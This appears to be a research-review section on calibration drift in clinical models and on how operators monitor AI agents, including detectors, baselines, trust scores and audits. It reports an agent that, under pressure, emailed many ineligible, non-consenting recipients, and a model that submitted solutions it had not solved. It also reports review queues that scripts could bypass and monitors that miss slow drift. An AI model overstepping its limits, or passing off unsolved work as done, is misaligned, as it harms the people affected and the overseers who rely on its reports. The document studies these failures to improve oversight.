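Model type may affect how fast calibration decays, but the evidence conflicts. In *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) found that random forests (collections of decision trees) and neural networks drifted less than regressions. *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models*, a review, cites a study of hospital readmissions in which logistic regression stayed well calibrated over time and the tree-based models became overconfident. In *Calibration Drift Among Regression and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) repeated the comparison of seven methods with models of 30-day mortality fitted to 2006 admissions. Again, the models' ranking of patients by risk held up,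 but their calibration got worse.

The Veterans Affairs studies ran old records through frozen models to show what would have happened if hospitals had used the models without updating them. However, no clinician was acting on the predictions. In live use, a doctor who sees a high predicted risk may prevent the injury, which makes the prediction look wrong.

### A detector that follows the calibration curve

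The 2017 study recommended updating models when they drift quickly, instead of once or twice a year. That requires a way to notice the drift, which Davis, Greevy and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating*, set out to provide. Their system works as follows:

1. Keep a curve that maps each prediction to the current estimate of the true risk.
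2. When a patient's outcome arrives, move the curve slightly towards it. This is online stochastic gradient descent.
3. Measure how far the original prediction is from the updated curve.
4. Feed these distances into an adaptive sliding window like ADWIN's, which raises an alarm when they grow.
5. Offer the recent part of the window as data for refitting the model.

In a simplified version for the invoice agent, the curve only adds a number b to the log-odds of each confidence. Each outcome changes b by 0.05 times the difference between the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for an error) and the curve's current estimate. Starting from b = 0, an error on an invoice marked 0.95 lowers b by 0.0475, and a success raises it by 0.0025. While one invoice in 20 is wrong, these changes cancel on average. If the success rate falls to 80%, b falls too, and after about 240 audited invoices the curve maps 0.95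 to roughly 0.85. A step size larger than 0.05 would follow the change faster but also react more to chance.

Davis and colleagues report that the system detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies. In the simulations, the data it provided for refitting came mostly from after the drift began; a mixture of old and new cases would only partly correct the model. Vanderbilt University Medical Center (2020), where the researchers work, describes updating on a fixed schedule as inefficient and sometimes harmful.

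During the first wave of COVID-19 in New York City, models that predicted patients' survival lost calibration as treatments and patients changed. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a system that checked calibration over the latest 2,000 patients, repeated the check after every 500 new patients, and updated the models when the error exceeded a limit. The updated models always outperformed the original ones. An agent's operator could use the same method, but it would require far more outcome labels than most operators have. At 35 random audits a day, an invoice agent's operator would need 57 days to collect the first 2,000 labels and another two weeks for each new check.

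### Recent clinical studies

Newer studies mostly show the same pattern. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, from 2026, took a model of severe tooth loss fitted to a 2016 US health survey and applied it unchanged to later rounds of the survey. By 2024 the model's AUROC had fallen only from 0.864 to 0.850, but its ECE had risen from 0.007 to 0.035, and the model predicted about 27% more cases than there were.

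On a different national survey, the same frozen model predicted about 26% too few cases. Lowering its predictions to fit the 2024 data would have made them worse on that survey. An operator who recalibrates an agent with outcomes from one branch could likewise harm its calibration at another.

How hard a repair is depends on the kind of drift. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* examined a Polish intensive-care registry covering 2010 to 2020 and found that 15 of 37 adjusted associations between risk factors and death had changed significantly. These changes partly cancelled each other out. The model's ranking of patients by risk held up in later patients, but it predicted too many deaths overall. The paper calls this level drift, which an operator can correct without rebuilding the model by shifting every prediction's log-odds by the same amount.

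Moving a model to a new site can damage calibration more. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* reports a thyroid-cancer model that kept an AUROC of nearly 0.90 on patients from another location, while its calibration slope fell to 0.304. The slope is the number by which the log-odds must be multiplied to fit the new outcomes, as in Platt scaling, so a value this far below 1 means the predictions were far too extreme. The slope correction alone would change a predicted 90% to 66%. The model faced a change of location rather than drift over time, which is similar to giving an existing agent to a new customer.

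A model's ranking of cases can get worse, and miscalibration isn't always harmful. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* reviews models of antibiotic resistance and cites one whose AUROC fell from above 0.93 to about 0.77 on outside data. Only one of the studies it covers measured drift prospectively, and that study found drift. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that predictions of delirium and sepsis lost some calibration over the years, but the change didn't affect the models' usefulness for clinical decisions.

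These models make one prediction per patient from structured data, and most of the changes were gradual. An agent chooses its own steps, and a supplier can replace one of its tools overnight. The clinical evidence therefore supports the general warning that good ranking performance can hide a loss of calibration, but it doesn't indicate how fast an agent's calibration will decay.

### Correct emails to the wrong people

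Voroshilov (2026), in *Intent Drift at SME Scale*, studied an agent whose individual outputs looked correct while its work as a whole broke the rules. The study simulates a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff, using 415 synthetic contact records and an email tool that writes to a log instead of sending email.

The agent, which ran on DeepSeek's chat model, had to send quarterly performance updates to current clients who were professional investors and had consented to marketing. In the main test, only 14 contacts met all three conditions. A scripted manager then complained up to six times that the agent had reached too few people, but never told it to ignore a condition. Voroshilov ran the test 15 times with the conditions written into the agent's instructions and 15 times without them:

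| Instructions | Runs with an overly broad contact search | Runs with emails to ineligible people |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions stated | 15 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Conditions left out | 15 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

The paper's abstract gives two breaches for the first row, but that figure is from a version with three complaints. In the largest run, the agent wrote to 220 people, of whom 206 were ineligible. The firm could not show that 131 of them, or 60% of all recipients, had consented. The abstract gives 94% for missing consent, which seems to be the share of recipients who were ineligible for any reason.

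Every email contained a correctly calculated return and a correct comparison with the benchmark. A compliance officer reading them one at a time would have found nothing to object to.

The drift in this study was in compliance, not calibration. The agent gave no confidence scores to compare with its success rate, and its tools and data didn't change during a run. But checks on single outputs fail to detect either kind of drift.

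Voroshilov argues that the breach appears only in the sequence of searches that produced the emails, but his results suggest a narrower conclusion. One control he tested compares each recipient with the authorized audience just before an email goes out. When that check and an activity log were the only controls, the agent searched too broadly in every run and tried to send two to twelve ineligible emails each time, but the check blocked all of them. So a check on a single action can work if it uses the right reference. For the renumbered catalogue, that reference would be the supplier's new code list.

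The simulation also accidentally produced some realistic tool failures. Early versions of the contact search ignored misspelled field names and returned the whole database, but the agent treated the results as filtered. Another tool returned the same plausible portfolio figures for every client, so the agent couldn't detect its own mistakes. A third fault kept the agent from reaching ineligible contacts however broadly it searched, so the breaches the study was meant to measure couldn't occur. No automated test caught this fault, and Voroshilov found it only by looking for ways the test environment might be protecting the agent. He had to discard 51 pilot runs because of such faults.

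He also designed the manager's messages, scored the breaches alone, and works commercially in AI governance. Only two runs used a second model. The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it happens in real firms.

### Confidence data can be wrong too

Jarmak, whose book on coding agents draws partly on systems she operates, describes a fault in a tool for labelling agent runs. The tool gives a confidence of 1.0 to every label it imports from files in an older format. She presents this as an illustration rather than evidence and doesn't measure its effect.

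The effect could be large. Suppose a log holds 1,000 new labels with a confidence of 0.80, of which 80% are right, and someone imports 500 old labels that are also 80% right but now have a recorded confidence of 1.0. Mean confidence rises to 0.87 and the log shows 7 points of overconfidence, although the labeller's accuracy never changed. If the operator compares the two periods, the old labels look 20 points overconfident and the new ones perfectly calibrated, so the change of file format looks like an improvement in calibration.

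An e-process would be affected more, because a failure at a confidence of 1.0 has a probability of zero if the confidence is right. A single wrong label in the import would make the evidence infinite and set off the alarm, so the import should not fill in missing confidence values.

Outcome data can be just as misleading. Jarmak cites 1,750 runs by four models on 50 tasks. One model submitted a solution in every one of its runs but solved the problem in only 44% of them. An operator who counted submissions as successes would have recorded a 100% success rate for that model.

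Records of human review also need checking. When Jarmak audited a queue that was supposed to hold certain actions until a person approved them, she found ways around it, including scripts that let actions through when a component was missing. In a system with a review threshold, such a fault would let low-confidence cases bypass human review while the logs still listed them as escalated. An operator would then overestimate how many errors reviewers had caught.

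She recommends storing the threshold and the grader's version with every reviewed sample so that later changes can be traced. This may not be enough, because a provider can replace a model without changing its name. Her own agents leave judgment calls for a person to decide each morning, but she hasn't measured how many defects that process misses. Her account is useful for finding ways monitoring can fail, but it gives no estimate of drift.

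### What practitioners told NIST

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers on monitoring AI after release. About 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies took part. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results. These are opinions and published arguments, so they show what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how often deployed systems drift.

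They list detecting drift as a barrier, along with the lack of reliable outcome data. One paper they quote describes outcome labels after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable." Participants also asked whether anyone had established a performance baseline, and called for agreed limits on how far a system may move from it before somebody investigates.

Several of the other difficulties would affect a calibration monitor directly:

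- Vendors release new versions faster than operators can check them, and the environment in which an agent works changes too.
- Logs are scattered across systems. An invoice agent's confidence might be in one database and the supplier's later complaint in another, with no shared identifier to connect them.
- Automated requests for feedback tend to get answers only from unhappy users, so they can't replace random audits.
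- Human review is expensive and hard to expand as quickly as an agent's workload.

Frequent recalibration can hide drift in a deployed agent's records. If an operator recalibrates an agent every week, a confidence of 0.90 in March and one of 0.90 in April may come from different raw scores. A record of only the adjusted scores can show stable calibration while the underlying agent gets steadily worse, so the operator should store both the raw and adjusted scores.

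### How a rolling baseline absorbs slow drift

Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* tells operators to collect two to four weeks of baseline data on each agent, including its escalation rate, its tool choices and the distribution of its confidence scores. Software then flags departures from this baseline. The guidance recommends updating the baseline weekly for agents that are still changing and monthly or less often for stable ones, because if it were never updated, the software would eventually flag normal behavior as unusual.

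This advice comes from a vendor, which gives no data on how well it works. The vendor criticizes fixed alarm thresholds for missing gradual drift, but a moving baseline can miss it too.

In the earlier example, a supplier migrates slowly and the agent's success rate starts at 94% and falls by 0.7 points a week. The operator audits 245 random invoices a week. The table compares each week's result with a frozen four-week baseline and with the average of the previous four weeks. The numbers in brackets give each difference as a multiple of its standard error, and an operator might raise an alarm when that multiple reaches 3.

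| Weeks of drift | Success rate | Below the frozen baseline | Below the previous four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.5% | 3.5 points (1.7) | 1.75 points (0.8) |
| 10 | 87.0% | 7.0 points (3.1) | 1.75 points (0.7) |
| 20 | 80.0% | 14.0 points (5.3) | 1.75 points (0.6) |

With the frozen baseline, the alarm comes after about ten weeks. The rolling baseline falls along with the agent's measure, so the difference between them never exceeds 1.75 points. If a measure falls by d each week and the baseline is the average of the last w weeks, the difference settles at d(w + 1)/2. A sudden drop stands out at first, but after four weeks the rolling baseline includes only weeks after the drop, and the agent looks normal again.

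AWS's software fits its own model of normal behaviour, so it won't follow this arithmetic exactly. But any baseline that learns from recent data treats a slow change as either drift or the new normal, and behavioural data such as the escalation rate isn't enough to determine which is correct.

An operator could keep a frozen baseline next to the rolling one and replace the frozen one only after verified outcomes show that the agent is still performing well. A monitor that compares confidence with outcomes has no baseline to update, because the correct calibration gap is always zero.

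### Adjusting autonomy automatically

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* proposes a system that compares an agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy and penalizes overconfident failures at twice the normal rate. The system calculates a trust score from 0 to 100 over the agent's last 50 actions, which determines what the agent may do. An agent that scores 91 or more has full access, and people check its work only afterwards. The post describes the design but reports no results.

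Accuracy makes up 25% of the score. The rest comes from safety, consistency, compliance and efficiency. If those four stay at 100, the agent keeps full access as long as

0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × accuracy ≥ 91

which holds until its accuracy falls below 64%. The renumbered catalogue might leave all four untouched, because the agent would keep using permitted tools in the usual order without retries. An invoice agent whose accuracy fell from 95% to 80% would drop from 98.75 to 95 and keep its full access. The design makes safety an independent floor so that other strengths can't hide a problem there, and an operator worried about calibration drift could do the same for accuracy.

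The system also adds a few artificial cases with known correct behaviour to the agent's normal work. Their results are available immediately, so there is no need to wait for a supplier to complain. However, the test checks whether the agent used the expected tools in the expected order, so an agent that looks up an invoice in the renumbered catalogue would still pass.

### One snapshot and no time series

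*Trace2Policy* (2026) reports how one decision system's confidence compared with its results. The system decides appeals and attaches a confidence level to each decision. In a set of 139 cases, it gave high confidence to 72 of its 103 correct decisions and to 23 of its 36 wrong ones:

| Confidence | Cases | Correct | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95 | 72 | 76% |
| Lower | 44 | 31 | 70% |

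The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If people reviewed every case without high confidence, they would check 32% of the cases, and the error rate among the rest would still be 24%, compared with 26% overall. The paper concludes that people can't use this signal to decide which cases need review.

A single count like this can't show drift, because the confidence level may have been uninformative from the start or may have become so after a change.

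None of these agent studies, practitioner accounts or industry guides contains a time series of an agent's confidence against its outcomes in live use. To build one, an operator would need to record, for each audited run, the date, the raw and adjusted confidence, the method that produced it, the model and tool versions, the probability that the run would be audited, and the verified outcome. Auditing 35 random runs a day would produce about 1,050 rows a month, enough to tell an error rate of 7% from an expected 5%.
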